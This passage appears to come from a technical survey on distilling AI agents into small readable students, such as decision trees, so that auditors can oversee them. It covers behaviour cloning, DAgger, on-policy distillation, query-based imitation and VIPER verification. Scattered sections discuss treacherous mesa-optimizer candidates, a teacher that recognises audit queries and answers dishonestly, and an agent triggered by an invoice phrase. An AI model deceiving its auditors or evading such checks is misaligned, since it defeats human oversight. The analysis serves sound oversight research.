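When auditors choose a tree small enough to read, they usually give up the key assumption that one candidate copies the teacher exactly. Bagnell considers this assumption "generally far too strict" even outside oversight. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* gives the distillation of a powerful teacher into a weaker student as an example of misspecification. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same example, though it is mainly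 about a separate difficulty, teachers that make random errors.

More recordings push a realizable student's error rate towards zero, so a large H² matters less and less. A misspecified student's error rate eventually stops falling. If no readable tree can get its error rate below 0.1%, the payments company could lose 19 requests per task however many logs it collects.

Log loss can also fail to distinguish a good tree from a terrible one. Suppose a branch ends in "approve" and gives "hold" a probability of zero. If the agent held even one request that reaches that branch, the tree's penalty is infinite. When every candidate tree has at least one such record, they all get the same infinite penalty. The auditors can avoid infinite penalties by having each branch end in a probability, such as "approve, 99%", but log loss may still select a poor tree.

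This can happen even with unlimited data. Suppose the agent always acts the same way in the same situation, and the company can choose between two small language models as the student. Both models choose each action at random, using the probabilities they assign to the possible actions.

- The "patchy" student copies the agent perfectly in 999 tasks out of 1,000. In the remaining one, it gives the agent's action a probability of only 1% at every step.
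- The "blurred" student gives the agent's action a probability of 99.6% at every step of every task.

The patchy student's average penalty per task is 200 × log(100) / 1,000, or about 0.92. The blurred student's is 200 × log(1/0.996), or about 0.80, so log loss favors the blurred student. But the blurred student departs from the agent at some point in 55% of tasks, compared with only 0.1% for the patchy student. Log loss penalizes confident errors so heavily that one very bad task outweighs small errors in all the others. An auditor might still reasonably distrust the patchy student, since the rare task it gets wrong could be the one in which the agent misbehaves.

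*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs* measures this loss by comparing the student that training selects with the best student in the class. With log loss, the selected student's squared distance from the teacher can be on the order of H times the best student's, and more data does not close this gap. For example, if H is 200 and the best student is at a squared distance of 0.001, log loss might select one at about 0.2.

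One possible remedy the paper examines is the ρ-estimator, which compares candidates on whole trajectories and limits how much any one trajectory can count. It removes the dependence on H, but it has to compare every candidate with every other, which is impractical for a large class. Comparing a short list takes little compute, so auditors could train several students on different parts of the records and use the estimator to choose among them. This protects against an unlucky sample, but the factor of H remains if all the students were trained with log loss.

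An auditor who can see the teacher's probabilities can mix a small share of them into the student's during training. No recorded action then has a probability near zero, which prevents the infinite penalties. The factor of H remains here too, and the paper proves that any method that adds up penalties step by step must lose a factor of this size on some problems. But the proof uses an artificial problem, with a separate rule for each step and a best student that differs from the teacher by an exponentially small amount. An ordinary payments tree might lose much less.

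Extra computation could help a little. For a simple class of language models, the paper shows that no efficient algorithm can remove nearly all of the dependence on H, if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. When there are only two possible actions, such as "approve" and "hold", an overseer can reduce the factor from H to about H/K for any fixed K, but the computation needed rises steeply with K.

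### Actions on a continuous scale

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the results above don't carry over to continuous actions, because they depend on the student choosing exactly the same action as the teacher most of the time. A student can do that when the only choices are to approve or hold a payment, but it will almost never exactly match a steering angle, or a payment amount if the agent had to choose one. A student that learns a smooth curve from n points can get to within about 1/n of it and still have no chance of hitting the exact value at a new point.

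They proved that these small misses can grow exponentially even when the effects of any disturbance die away and the actions of both teacher and student change smoothly with the situation. For some systems of this kind, the loss on the student's own runs is on the order of 1.05^H times the smallest error achievable on the teacher's data, up to a ceiling. With H = 200, that factor is about 17,000. In some systems that are unstable unless the teacher controls them, the factor is 2^H, and no student or algorithm that learns only from the teacher's ordinary runs can avoid it. These are worst cases designed for a proof, and errors may grow far less in most systems.

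The proof uses pairs of systems that look identical in the recordings. In a simplified version, x is the distance from the intended path and u is the student's correction. At each step, x becomes ρx + u in one system and −ρx + u in the other, where ρ is greater than 1. The teacher stays on the path, so the student cannot tell from the recordings which system it is in. For small deviations, a smooth student's correction is roughly proportional to x, so u ≈ kx. Each step then multiplies the deviation by about k + ρ in one system and k − ρ in the other. No value of k makes both factors smaller than 1 in size, so the error must grow in at least one of the systems.

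Simchowitz and colleagues also trained a neural network by behaviour cloning on the stable system they designed for the proof. During training, the network's error on held-out teacher data fell, while its deviation from the path on its own runs rose. Random actions kept the system closer to the path than any of the policies they trained. An auditor who looked only at the teacher's data would have concluded that the network was improving.

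#### Remedies

Better data can prevent the exponential growth. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that ordinary behaviour cloning loses at most an amount roughly proportional to the horizon times the error on the teacher's data, provided that the teacher's recordings cover a wide enough range of situations and the teacher can steady the system after a disturbance.

In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved that two practices common in robotics also avoid this problem. In action chunking, the student chooses several actions at once and carries them all out before it looks at the result. If the system is stable by itself, disturbances die away while the student carries out these actions, and the student has fewer chances to react to its own errors and make them worse.

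The other practice is exploratory data collection, which adds random noise to the teacher's actions during some of the recordings. The teacher drifts slightly off course, and the recordings show how it recovers. This works even if the system is unstable on its own, as long as the teacher can stabilise it. On a simulated running robot, adding enough noise worked about as well as more elaborate methods that collect data in several rounds. The overseer doesn't need to query the teacher about the student's mistakes, but existing logs would not be enough, because the overseer needs permission to run the teacher with added noise.

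Experiments on robot tasks in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) suggested that chunking mainly helps students with short memories imitate teachers whose actions depend on earlier events. Students with enough memory did best when they checked the result after every action. Compounding errors also mattered, but less. So if chunking improves a student, an auditor can't conclude that compounding error was the original problem.

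Another option is to round continuous actions to a limited set of values, so that log loss works again. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, proved that the damage from rounding grows only polynomially with the horizon, provided the system is stable and the rounded policy changes smoothly with the situation. Without that smoothness, rounding errors that are tiny on the teacher's data can lead to large losses. Readable students may not meet this condition, since a decision tree with a fixed action at the end of each branch jumps from one action to another.

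### How an auditor can detect the problem

Recorded demonstrations can't show what the student does after a mistake, because they contain only situations that the teacher reached. The auditors need to run the student, for example in a simulation of the payments system where no money moves. At each step, they can ask the teacher what it would do in the same situation. They should report disagreement for each step, since an average over the whole task can hide a rise towards the end.

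The table shows the expected results if the tree has an error rate of 0.1% on the agent's runs. The last two columns give the share of requests spoilt by a mistake when the tree acts.

| Request | Disagreement on the agent's runs | Tree's own runs, if a mistake spoils every later step | Tree's own runs, if a mistake costs five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10th | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
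| 100th | 0.1% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 200th | 0.1% | 18.1% | 0.5% |

The test can be small. In 100 of the agent's recorded tasks, the tree would disagree with the agent on only about 20 of 20,000 requests. If one mistake spoils the rest of a task, about 18 of 100 tasks run by the tree would go wrong.

The auditors can also vary the task's length. If the tree recovers from its mistakes, doubling the number of requests should roughly double the loss. If it never recovers, the loss should rise about fourfold, from about 5 spoilt requests in a task of 100 to about 19 in a task of 200. With continuous actions, the loss could grow even faster.

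Agreement can be misleading even on the student's own runs. Suppose the tree wrongly approves a large payment that uses up the day's budget. The tree then holds every remaining request, as the agent would in the same situation, so the two agree on every later request even though the task has gone badly. The auditors should therefore also compare the situations that the agent and the tree each reach, such as the average budget left after each request. They can do this even if the developer doesn't let them query the agent about new situations.

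The results matter most to a company that plans to let the tree decide, because the tree's mistakes will then determine which situations it faces. The proof about large payments to suppliers with new bank details still holds when a task goes wrong, but the rest of the work may be poor. If the company keeps the agent in charge of decisions, the tree's mistakes don't affect the requests the agent receives, so fidelity on the agent's own runs is the more relevant figure for judging the agent's individual decisions. Compounding error becomes a problem again if the auditors use the tree to simulate whole tasks, for example to predict how much money the agent will approve in a day.

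## Correcting the student by querying the teacher

Query-based correction trains the student on the teacher's answers about situations the student itself has reached, which recordings of the teacher can miss. The developer has to do more than hand over logs, because the overseer must be able to query the teacher about situations it chooses during training.

### DAgger

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is the best-known method of this kind. For the payments tree, the procedure that Ross and colleagues published in 2011 would have five steps:

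1. Record the agent on some tasks and train a first tree on the recordings.
2. Let the current tree run new tasks in a simulation.
3. At every request the tree reaches, ask the agent what it would do and record the answer. The tree's own decision still stands, so the task continues from the tree's mistakes.
4. Add these situations and answers to all the data collected so far, and train a new tree on everything.
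5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the tree that does best on fresh tasks.

The first few students can be so poor that they spend their runs in situations a better student would never meet. Ross and colleagues therefore let the overseer hand some decisions to the teacher in the early rounds, as long as the teacher's share falls towards zero.

One test of DAgger used the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track from which the kart could fall. As in the driving example in the previous section, more recordings of a person driving didn't help. With DAgger, each round added one lap of about 1,000 labelled images. The student almost never fell off after five rounds, and never after 15.

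In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that could simulate the game's future exactly. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so a student trained on its recordings often got stuck when right up against one. Students trained with DAgger reached such spots during training and learned how to get free from the actions the planner chose there.

#### The guarantee

The proof compares the students with the best that any single student could have done in hindsight. Let ℓ_i(π) be the error rate of policy π in the situations that the i-th student reached, and let π_i be that student. Let ε_N be the lowest average error rate that any one student in the class could have achieved across all N rounds. A training method has the "no-regret" property if

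(1/N) Σ_i ℓ_i(π_i) ≤ ε_N + γ_N

where γ_N shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. The left side is the average error rate of the students on their own runs. At least one student must do no worse than the average, so its error rate ε is at most ε_N + γ_N. The bound from the previous section then applies, so this student loses at most uHε compared with the teacher, where u is the largest loss from one wrong action if the teacher acts afterwards.

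That maximum covers every situation the student reaches, so one kind of irrecoverable mistake can make u large even if the student rarely makes it. If a wrong approval can use up the budget early in the day, u is close to 200, and the bound is no better than the quadratic one for behaviour cloning.

The auditors can estimate u in a simulation by forcing a wrong decision at some request, letting the agent finish the task, and comparing the result with a run in which the agent made that decision itself. If a few kinds of mistake are much worse than the rest, the tree's training should prioritize those cases. VIPER, the version of DAgger that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama designed for decision trees, is based on this idea.

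DAgger doesn't require any of the possible students to match the teacher exactly. If no readable tree does, ε_N stays above zero. However, Ross and colleagues' proof assumes either a strongly convex loss (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) or another no-regret method, and standard algorithms for growing decision trees meet neither condition. The proof also requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to u × H, far more than the 15 that were enough for the kart.

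Query-based correction can also make a small tree worse as evidence about the teacher. A tree with a dozen questions has to use some of them on situations that only the tree gets into, so it may copy the agent less accurately on the agent's own runs. That loss outweighs the benefit of correction if the company is going to keep the agent in charge.

### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation applies this idea to language models. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes a process in which the student writes a response and the teacher supplies guidance along the way. Each situation is a prefix, meaning the prompt plus the text written so far, and training moves the student's next-token probabilities at that prefix towards the teacher's. If the student makes a mistake in the third line of a calculation, a recording of the teacher's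 own solution doesn't show how to continue from there, but the overseer can query the teacher for its continuation.

DAgger keeps the data from earlier students, while strict on-policy distillation uses only text from the current student. Having the teacher rescore old text doesn't make it on-policy, because the current student might no longer write it.

#### Forward and reverse losses

Let q(a) be the teacher's probability for the next token a, and p(a) the student's. Two common measures of the gap between them are both forms of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

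Forward KL = Σ_a q(a) log(q(a) / p(a))

Reverse KL = Σ_a p(a) log(p(a) / q(a))

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the student's probabilities are identical to the teacher's, so the choice between them matters most when the student is misspecified. Forward KL penalises the student for giving a low probability to something the teacher often does, while reverse KL penalises it for often doing something the teacher rarely does.

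Suppose the payments agent can approve a payment, hold it and email the supplier, or hold it and phone the supplier. In one situation, neither of two possible students can match the agent exactly.

| | Teacher | Even student | Narrow student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold and email | 49.5% | 33.3% | 98% |
| Hold and phone | 49.5% | 33.3% | 1% |
| Approve | 1% | 33.3% | 1% |
| Forward KL | | 0.36 | 1.59 |
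| Reverse KL | | 0.91 | 0.63 |

Forward KL favours the even student, which approves far too many payments, while reverse KL favours the narrow student, which almost never phones. The narrow student is the safer replacement because it nearly always holds the payment. But auditors who used it as evidence would wrongly conclude that the agent hardly ever phones suppliers, and if the phone calls were the problem, they would probably miss it. The even student would show them the calls, along with many approvals the agent would not have made.

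The two losses also require different access to the teacher. Sriraman and colleagues estimate forward KL by sampling one token from the teacher at each prefix, whereas their estimate of reverse KL uses the teacher's probability for a token the student chose. An outside auditor who cannot see the teacher's probabilities can therefore use only forward KL, and only if the developer's interface lets the teacher continue text the student began.

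A common shortcut for reverse KL scores only the token the student chose, which can hide rare behaviour. If the teacher gives that token a lower probability than the student does, training makes it less likely but doesn't teach the student what to choose instead. Song and Zheng explain that the other tokens gain probability in proportion to what the student already gives them, so a token the student is very unlikely to choose gains little, even if the teacher gives it a high probability. Scoring every possible token avoids this but requires the teacher's probabilities for all of them.

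A stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student. Song and Zheng cite experiments by Busbridge and colleagues in which improving the teacher at first helped, and then harmed, a student of fixed size and training budget. The students in those experiments were trained on existing text, not on text they had written. An overseer who wants a replacement for the capable model could choose a weaker teacher, but one who wants evidence about a particular model has to use that model as the teacher.

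### Teachers that make random mistakes

Foster and colleagues' results, described in the previous section, imply that training on recordings is already close to the best possible if the teacher is reliable and the student can copy it exactly. Yet on-policy distillation often does better in practice, even when both models have the same architecture. Sriraman and colleagues suggest that the teacher's random errors may be the reason.

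In their model, the teacher follows a "clean" policy with probability 1 − r at each step, and otherwise draws its action from a noise distribution. The overseer wants a student that matches the clean policy. Suppose that the clean policy always takes the same action in the same situation, and that the overseer knows r and the noise distribution. With n recorded trajectories, the squared distance between the student's trajectories and the clean policy's is then at most a constant times

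(1 − r)^−(H+2) × log(|Π| / δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. Without noise, the first factor is 1 and the formula has the same form as Foster and colleagues' result. With noise, the factor shows how many times more recordings the overseer needs for the same guarantee.

| Horizon | r = 0.1% | r = 1% | r = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 14 |
| 200 | 1.2 | 7.6 | 32,000 |
| 400 | 1.5 | 57 | 900 million |

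The factor grows so fast because few recordings are free of noise. With r = 5% and H = 200, only about one in 28,500 has no noisy step. In the worst case, the steps after the first noisy one reveal nothing more about the clean policy, so only noise-free recordings show what that policy does near the end of the task. Sriraman and colleagues constructed tasks in which any method that learns only from recordings needs exponentially many of them. Ignoring constants, their lower bound on the factor is about r(1 − r)^−(H+1), or 1,500 for the same r and H.

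#### What queries save

When the student runs the task, a wrong answer from the teacher spoils one training example but doesn't affect what happens next, because the next query starts from the state the student has reached.

For a clean policy that always acts the same way in the same situation, Sriraman and colleagues proved a bound that doesn't depend on the horizon. Let α be an upper limit on r, and let ρ be the highest probability that the noise gives to any single action. After n student runs, with a query at every step, the expected squared distance is at most a constant times

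log |Π| / ((1 − α(1 + ρ))² × n)

If the noise affects at most 5% of the agent's decisions and picks "approve" or "hold" at random, α is 0.05 and ρ is 0.5. The noise then multiplies the number of runs needed by about 1.2, compared with 32,000 for recordings. The overseer doesn't need to know r or the noise distribution, but α(1 + ρ) must be less than 1 so that the correct action remains more likely than any particular error. Some such condition is necessary to distinguish the policy from the noise.

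The advantage is smaller if the clean policy acts partly at random. For a known noise distribution, the number of runs needed grows with H² / (1 − r)². With r = 5% and H = 200, this is about 44,000, compared with roughly 600,000 for recordings under the same conditions. At H = 400, the figures are about 180,000 and 17 billion. These are upper bounds without their constants, so they are a better guide to growth than to the number of runs a real project would need.

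The algorithm behind this second result, NAIL, keeps a weight for every possible student. In each round, it runs a weighted mixture of them, queries the teacher at every step, and raises the weights of the students that gave high probabilities to the teacher's answers. This is impractical when there are many possible students, so Sriraman and colleagues tested a simpler version. Its main difference from ordinary on-policy distillation is that the student always picks its most likely token during training instead of sampling from its probabilities.

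In the first test, small language models added 31 numbers modulo 7, writing down the running total after each number. Each token had a 20% chance of being affected by noise, and after the first wrong total, everything the teacher wrote was random, so only about 0.3% of recorded solutions would be free of errors. The forward and reverse versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy. Behaviour cloning and both versions of ordinary on-policy distillation learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions with the teacher. Without noise, most methods worked, and behaviour cloning was the fastest.

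Having the student write its own text was therefore not enough. When it chose tokens at random, it probably made early errors, after which the teacher's answers were useless.

The second test used GSM-8K, a set of school maths word problems. The teacher was a Gemma 3 model with a billion parameters, and the student was a version about a quarter of the size. At a temperature of 1, the teacher solved 59.89% of the problems, and all the query-based methods clearly outperformed behaviour cloning. Raising the teacher's temperature to 4 reduced its score to 0%, and only the reverse version of NAIL then produced a student that could solve any problems. A plausible explanation is that a higher temperature makes the sampled answers incoherent but doesn't change which token is most probable, and reverse KL uses the teacher's probabilities directly. Both experiments were small, and the second used a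 kind of noise that the theory doesn't cover.

Removing noise is useful only if the student will replace the teacher. Suppose the agent approves 1% of fraudulent payments at random. A student that learned the clean policy would hold every fraudulent payment, which is what the company wants from a replacement. But if the agent stays in use, those random approvals are part of the risk, and an audit of the cleaned-up student would not reveal them. Recordings are enough to copy the agent together with its noise, because Foster and colleagues' guarantee then applies without the extra factor.

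### Querying only when the candidates disagree

The methods described so far use many runs and usually query the teacher at every step. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) considers a student that starts work immediately in an environment that never resets. For example, a sales representative who offends a client can't start the relationship again. At each step, the student has to decide whether to act on its own or query the teacher.

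It begins with a list of candidate models of the teacher, each with a prior weight that reflects how plausible it seemed at the start. After each query, the student multiplies every candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate gave to the teacher's answer, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. These are the posterior weights. The student then takes three steps:

1. It ranks the candidates by posterior weight. It keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that candidate and all those ranked above it. (This α is a setting that the designer chooses, not the noise limit in the previous formula.)
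2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining candidates assigns to it.
3. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it asks the teacher to choose the action.

Suppose two candidate models of the payments agent remain, one that gives "approve" a probability of 90% and one that gives it 70%. The student approves with probability 70%, holds with probability 10%, and queries the teacher with the remaining 20%. If a third candidate that gives "approve" only 10% also remains, the student approves with probability 10%, holds with probability 10%, and queries with probability 80%.

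#### Why unlikely events stay unlikely

The student's caution limits how far its behaviour can depart from the teacher's. Let d(a) be the teacher's true probability of taking action a, and θ the probability of a query. If the true model is among the remaining candidates, the student takes action a without a query with probability at most d(a). Queries add θ × d(a), because the teacher then chooses the action. The total probability of action a is therefore at most (1 + θ) × d(a), which is zero if the teacher would never take it. If the query probabilities add up to no more than S in every possible run, no sequence of events can be more than e^S times as likely as it would be with the teacher in charge. For S = 5, that is about 150 times.

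The guarantee therefore depends on the true model staying in the running and on queries becoming rare. Let w be the true model's prior weight and |A| the number of possible actions. Cohen and colleagues proved that the true model always stays in the running with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. They also proved that the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

s = |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³

Their theorem on unlikely events combines the two results. Suppose an event would happen within t steps with probability p if the teacher acted throughout. With the student in charge, the probability that it happens while the true model stays in the running is at most about

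t² × s / L³, where L = log(t² × s / 27p)

apart from a small correction to L. The bound falls to zero as p does, but only as the cube of a logarithm, so it is useful only for events that the teacher makes almost inconceivably rare.

Cohen and colleagues also ran a toy example in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to three demanding clients. Each recommendation specifies four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and each client quits if the pattern of recommendations clearly fails to match their tastes. The student had about half a million candidate models of the agent. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it queried the agent about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. Most steps involved no client, so the student queried the agent on roughly 4% of client requests.

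This is far better than the theorem guarantees. In the toy example, s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which would allow a query at every step for longer than any machine could run. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α "unfortunate" and don't know whether they could improve it. The theorems show that the student eventually stops needing much help, but the only evidence that this can happen quickly is a simple example designed by the researchers.

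The method is also poorly suited to producing a readable student. It requires the true model of the teacher to be on the list of candidates, so the student has to be able to represent everything the teacher does. Cohen remarked in a 2021 forum post presenting the work, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, that the imitator can simply be bigger than the demonstrator. Auditors who distil a model to inspect it usually want a student smaller than the teacher.

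#### Candidates with aims of their own

The forum post was mainly about a different danger, that one of the candidates might be a program with its own aims, which predicts the teacher correctly until a wrong prediction would serve those aims. Researchers call such a program a mesa-optimizer, and the problem of stopping training from selecting one "inner alignment". Cohen argued that the method limits the harm because, as long as the true model is still among the candidates, a treacherous candidate's wrong prediction will disagree with the true model's, which makes a query more likely.

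One commenter objected that this could take far too many queries. Suppose there are N candidates, and each of the N − 1 bad ones wrongly flags a different decision. The student would have to query the teacher about every decision, so the number of queries would grow in proportion to 1/w. For a complicated teacher, w could be extremely small.

A reply in the same discussion sketched a rule that needs fewer queries, for a teacher that always acts the same way in the same situation. Let M be the total prior weight of the treacherous candidates and w the prior weight of the true model. The student acts only when the candidates that favour one action outweigh the others by more than M, or when all candidates agree. The number of queries is then roughly log(1/M) + M/w. If the treacherous candidates have 10% of the prior weight and the true model has 0.1%, the student needs about 100 queries.

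The first commenter accepted the calculation but thought M/w might be as large as 2¹⁰⁰. Cohen expected a much smaller ratio because a treacherous program has to work out both what the teacher would do and when to betray its users, so it should be longer than an honest one and start with less weight. The commenter replied that a short program can generate a longer one, so a treacherous program that works out how the teacher behaves might be shorter than a direct description of the teacher. They didn't settle how large the ratio is likely to be, and the practicality of the method depends heavily on it.

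Another objection was that real neural networks don't keep a weighted list of candidates. The researcher who coined the term "inner alignment" first wrote that Cohen had assumed the problem away, then withdrew the comment after another participant explained that the list represents the training process, not the finished model. But the researcher still thought most of the danger comes from how ordinary training differs from such a list, because ordinary training searches for a single network that works.

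Other participants suggested training several networks from different random starting points and querying the teacher when they disagree. The critic answered that networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike, so they might all make the same mistake. Auditors who use agreement between several students as a sign of reliability face the same problem, and should at least vary the training data and the type of model.

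### What the guarantees assume

All these results assume that the teacher answers a query with what it would do if it were in charge. That assumption can be false even if the teacher has no intent to deceive. Zeng and colleagues point out in their study of robots that people who give demonstrations rely on earlier events and on information that nobody records. A language-model agent's decisions may likewise depend on what it has already done in the task. If the auditors show the payments agent one request in isolation, they remove that history. If they show it the whole task, the history contains the tree's decisions, which the agent might recognise as not its own.

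The auditors can test for this by presenting situations from the agent's recorded runs as queries and comparing the answers with what the agent did. A mismatch would show that the queries are unreliable, but matching answers would reassure the auditors only about ordinary situations. The teacher could still be recognising queries and answering them dishonestly, which a later section covers. Cohen and colleagues' theorem on unlikely events explicitly excludes this problem by assuming that neither the teacher nor the environment reacts to whether the student or the teacher chose an earlier action.

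The teacher must also be competent in situations that only a weaker student would reach. Song and Zheng warn that even a capable teacher can be misleading after a student's error. The payments agent may never have seen a task in which the budget ran out after ten requests, because it doesn't make the mistakes that lead there. Its answers could then be little better than guesses, but they would enter the training data as if they were correct. The test for estimating u can also help check for this problem. If the agent does badly when it takes over after the tree's mistakes, the auditors shouldn't train the tree on its answers in those situations.

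Finally, both guarantees use the teacher as the standard of safety. DAgger's bound limits how much worse than the teacher a student can be, and Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers only events that would be unlikely if the teacher were acting. These are natural goals when the teacher is a human expert, as in their example, but in oversight the teacher is the model whose safety is in doubt. If the payments agent approves every invoice that contains a certain phrase, the tree will learn to do the same from the agent's answers to queries. The company then has to rely on what the auditors can prove about the tree itself.

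This dependence can be useful to auditors who want evidence about the teacher. Cohen and colleagues observe that the teacher may cause events that the student never would, but the student would cause none that the teacher never would. If their assumptions hold and the student often does something harmful, that behaviour can't be extremely rare in the teacher. But the teacher may also do harmful things that the student doesn't, because a student that gives each action the lowest plausible probability will tend to avoid the actions on which the candidates disagree and refer those decisions to the teacher. Some of the teacher's harmful behaviour may therefore appear only in its answers to queries, so auditors should examine those answers as well as the student.

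## Auditing the student and carrying the result back to the teacher

After training, the auditors have to establish what the student does. If the teacher stays in use, they also need a reason to believe that the finding applies to the teacher. VIPER, a method Bastani and colleagues published in 2018, is the founding example of auditing the student. It turns a neural network trained by reinforcement learning into a decision tree that a computer can check.

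### How VIPER trains a tree

VIPER follows the DAgger loop, in which the student runs the task and the teacher labels the situations that come up. Before training each new tree, VIPER also draws a training set from everything collected so far, picking each situation with a probability proportional to its weight. Situations where a mistake would do more harm have higher weights, so they appear more often in the training data.

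The weights come from the teacher's estimates of future reward. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s and then letting the teacher act, and let V(s) be the total if the teacher acts from the start. The weight of a situation is

w(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

which is the loss from the worst available action. In the video game Pong, the weight is small while the ball is moving away from the paddle and large just before the ball arrives. For the payments agent, a €20 invoice would get a small weight and a €500,000 invoice from an impostor a large one.

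Bastani and colleagues show why this matters with an invented task in a corridor with a prize near each end. The teacher walks left and steps down at the last moment to collect the larger prize. A student that always walks left agrees with the teacher at every step except the last and earns nothing, while one that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere but collects a prize nearly as large. A small tree can't copy everything, so it should use its questions to distinguish the situations where a mistake loses a lot of reward. In theory, weighting errors by the reward they lose also removes the factor u, the largest loss from a single mistake, from DAgger's guarantee. As with DAgger, the proof doesn't strictly cover decision trees.

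Some teachers supply action probabilities but no estimates of reward. For these, VIPER uses the logarithm of each probability in place of Q. This substitute can mislead auditors because it gives less weight to a decision on which the agent is nearly undecided than to one on which it is confident, even if the undecided one could cost the company far more.

On the Atari version of Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that earned the maximum score of 21, while plain DAgger needed 7,967 nodes. For a score of 20, VIPER's tree had 127 nodes and DAgger's had 3,459. The students received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as numbers, not the picture on the screen. Harder tasks still took large trees. On a simulated running robot, a tree with 9,757 nodes earned 4,014 points, compared with its teacher's 4,189. Even the 769-node tree contains 384 tests, so software has to do the auditing.

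### What a solver can prove about a tree

Every path through a decision tree is a short list of inequalities, such as "the ball is left of this point and moving faster than that". Standard solvers handle such lists well. Bastani and colleagues first used one to measure robustness, meaning how far the inputs can change before the tree picks a different action. The solver took under three seconds for each of five situations in Atari Pong. They then ran Reluplex, a tool for verifying neural networks, on the same five situations, using a network they had trained for the purpose. Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of them and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

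Robustness is a modest property compared with never losing a game. Proving that a decision tree never loses requires exact rules for how the game responds to each move, which weren't available for Atari Pong. The proof therefore used a toy version in which a wall replaces the opponent and the player must keep the ball from passing the paddle. Because a game can go on forever, the proof covers one bounce that then repeats: whenever the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and moves down, it will be moving up again within 40 steps. The game and the tree both follow linear rules that change from region to region, so this claim becomes a large but finite combination of linear inequalities. The solver Z3 then searched for a counterexample, which would describe a game the tree could lose. If none exists, the tree never loses.

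The tree had 31 nodes and had played perfectly in ordinary tests, but Z3 found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle swung back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues found two repairs. One added a question at the top of the tree that leads to a safer move in that region, and the other made the paddle slightly longer. With either repair, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

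The audit and the proof are enough for someone who wants the tree to play the game, but someone who wants to know about the neural network has learned much less from them. In a footnote, Bastani and colleagues report that the network did not have this fault, but add that "we have no way of knowing if other counterexamples exist for that controller". The audit found a fault that only the student had, and the proof that followed covered only the repaired student.

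Students often have traits that their teachers lack. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a decision tree replaced a network that controlled a machine by applying a smoothly varying force. The tree succeeded in all 50 test runs, but it switched rapidly between a few fixed levels of force. An auditor who studied the tree might worry about motor wear that the network would not cause.

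False alarms of this kind are easy to clear up, because the auditors can put the teacher in the situation that exposed the student's fault and see what it does. If the audit finds no fault in the student, they have no such situation to try.

The proofs also depend on a model of the world. In another task, a cart has to keep a pole upright while moving to the right. A tree with a single question earned the maximum reward, and Z3 proved that the pole stays up, but only for the first ten steps and with simplified physics. When the cart had only to keep the pole up, both the tree and its teacher earned the maximum reward, but neither was stable in the engineering sense of settling at the upright position, which the reward did not require. Bastani and colleagues got a provably stable tree only by switching to a different teacher, a classical controller designed for stability.

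### Reward against fidelity

VIPER's weights favour students that perform well, but a student can perform well without resembling the teacher. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, object that the method never measures fidelity directly. In their tests on battles in the strategy game StarCraft II with three units on each side, VIPER's trees chose the teacher's action 66.0% of the time and DAgger's trees 71.7%. Their method, FIPE, subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the student departs from the teacher, and its trees reached 89.3%.

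With eight units on each side, fidelity turned out to be almost useless as a guide to results:

| Student | Agreement with the teacher | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER tree | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| DAgger tree | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| FIPE tree | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| FIPE, nearest neighbour | 77.4% | 64.3% |
| FIPE, support vector machine | 76.9% | 78.8% |

The last two students are other simple kinds of model. Two students in this table agree with the teacher at rates within half a percentage point of each other, but one wins over a hundred times as many battles as the other.

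Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, criticise VIPER for the opposite fault, copying too much. They compared its trees with trees built without a teacher to maximise reward directly, allowing each tree at most seven questions. After two hours of computation, the direct method did at least as well on 11 of 13 small tasks. One of the largest differences was on a slippery 12-by-12 grid with holes, where the direct trees scored 0.68 and VIPER's scored 0.19, on a scale from 0 for random play to 1 for the best possible play. VIPER had used part of its tree for the right side of the grid, which the teacher often crossed but the tree's policy never reached.

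That effort is wasted if the tree is going to replace the teacher, but an auditor of the teacher needs it, because it ensures that the tree describes what the teacher does in the situations the teacher encounters. A company that only wants a small, safe program may therefore do better without a teacher, provided it can write down a complete mathematical model of the task, but a program built that way provides no evidence about the AI system it replaces.

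Vos and Verwer also ran a tool, dtcontrol, that grows a decision tree until it copies the teacher exactly. In a world with 125 situations, its tree needed 68 questions, though seven were enough to play equally well. Any proof about an exact copy also holds for the teacher. But exact copying requires a complete list of situations, which nobody could write for an agent that reads invoices and letters.

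### A test of transfer with drones

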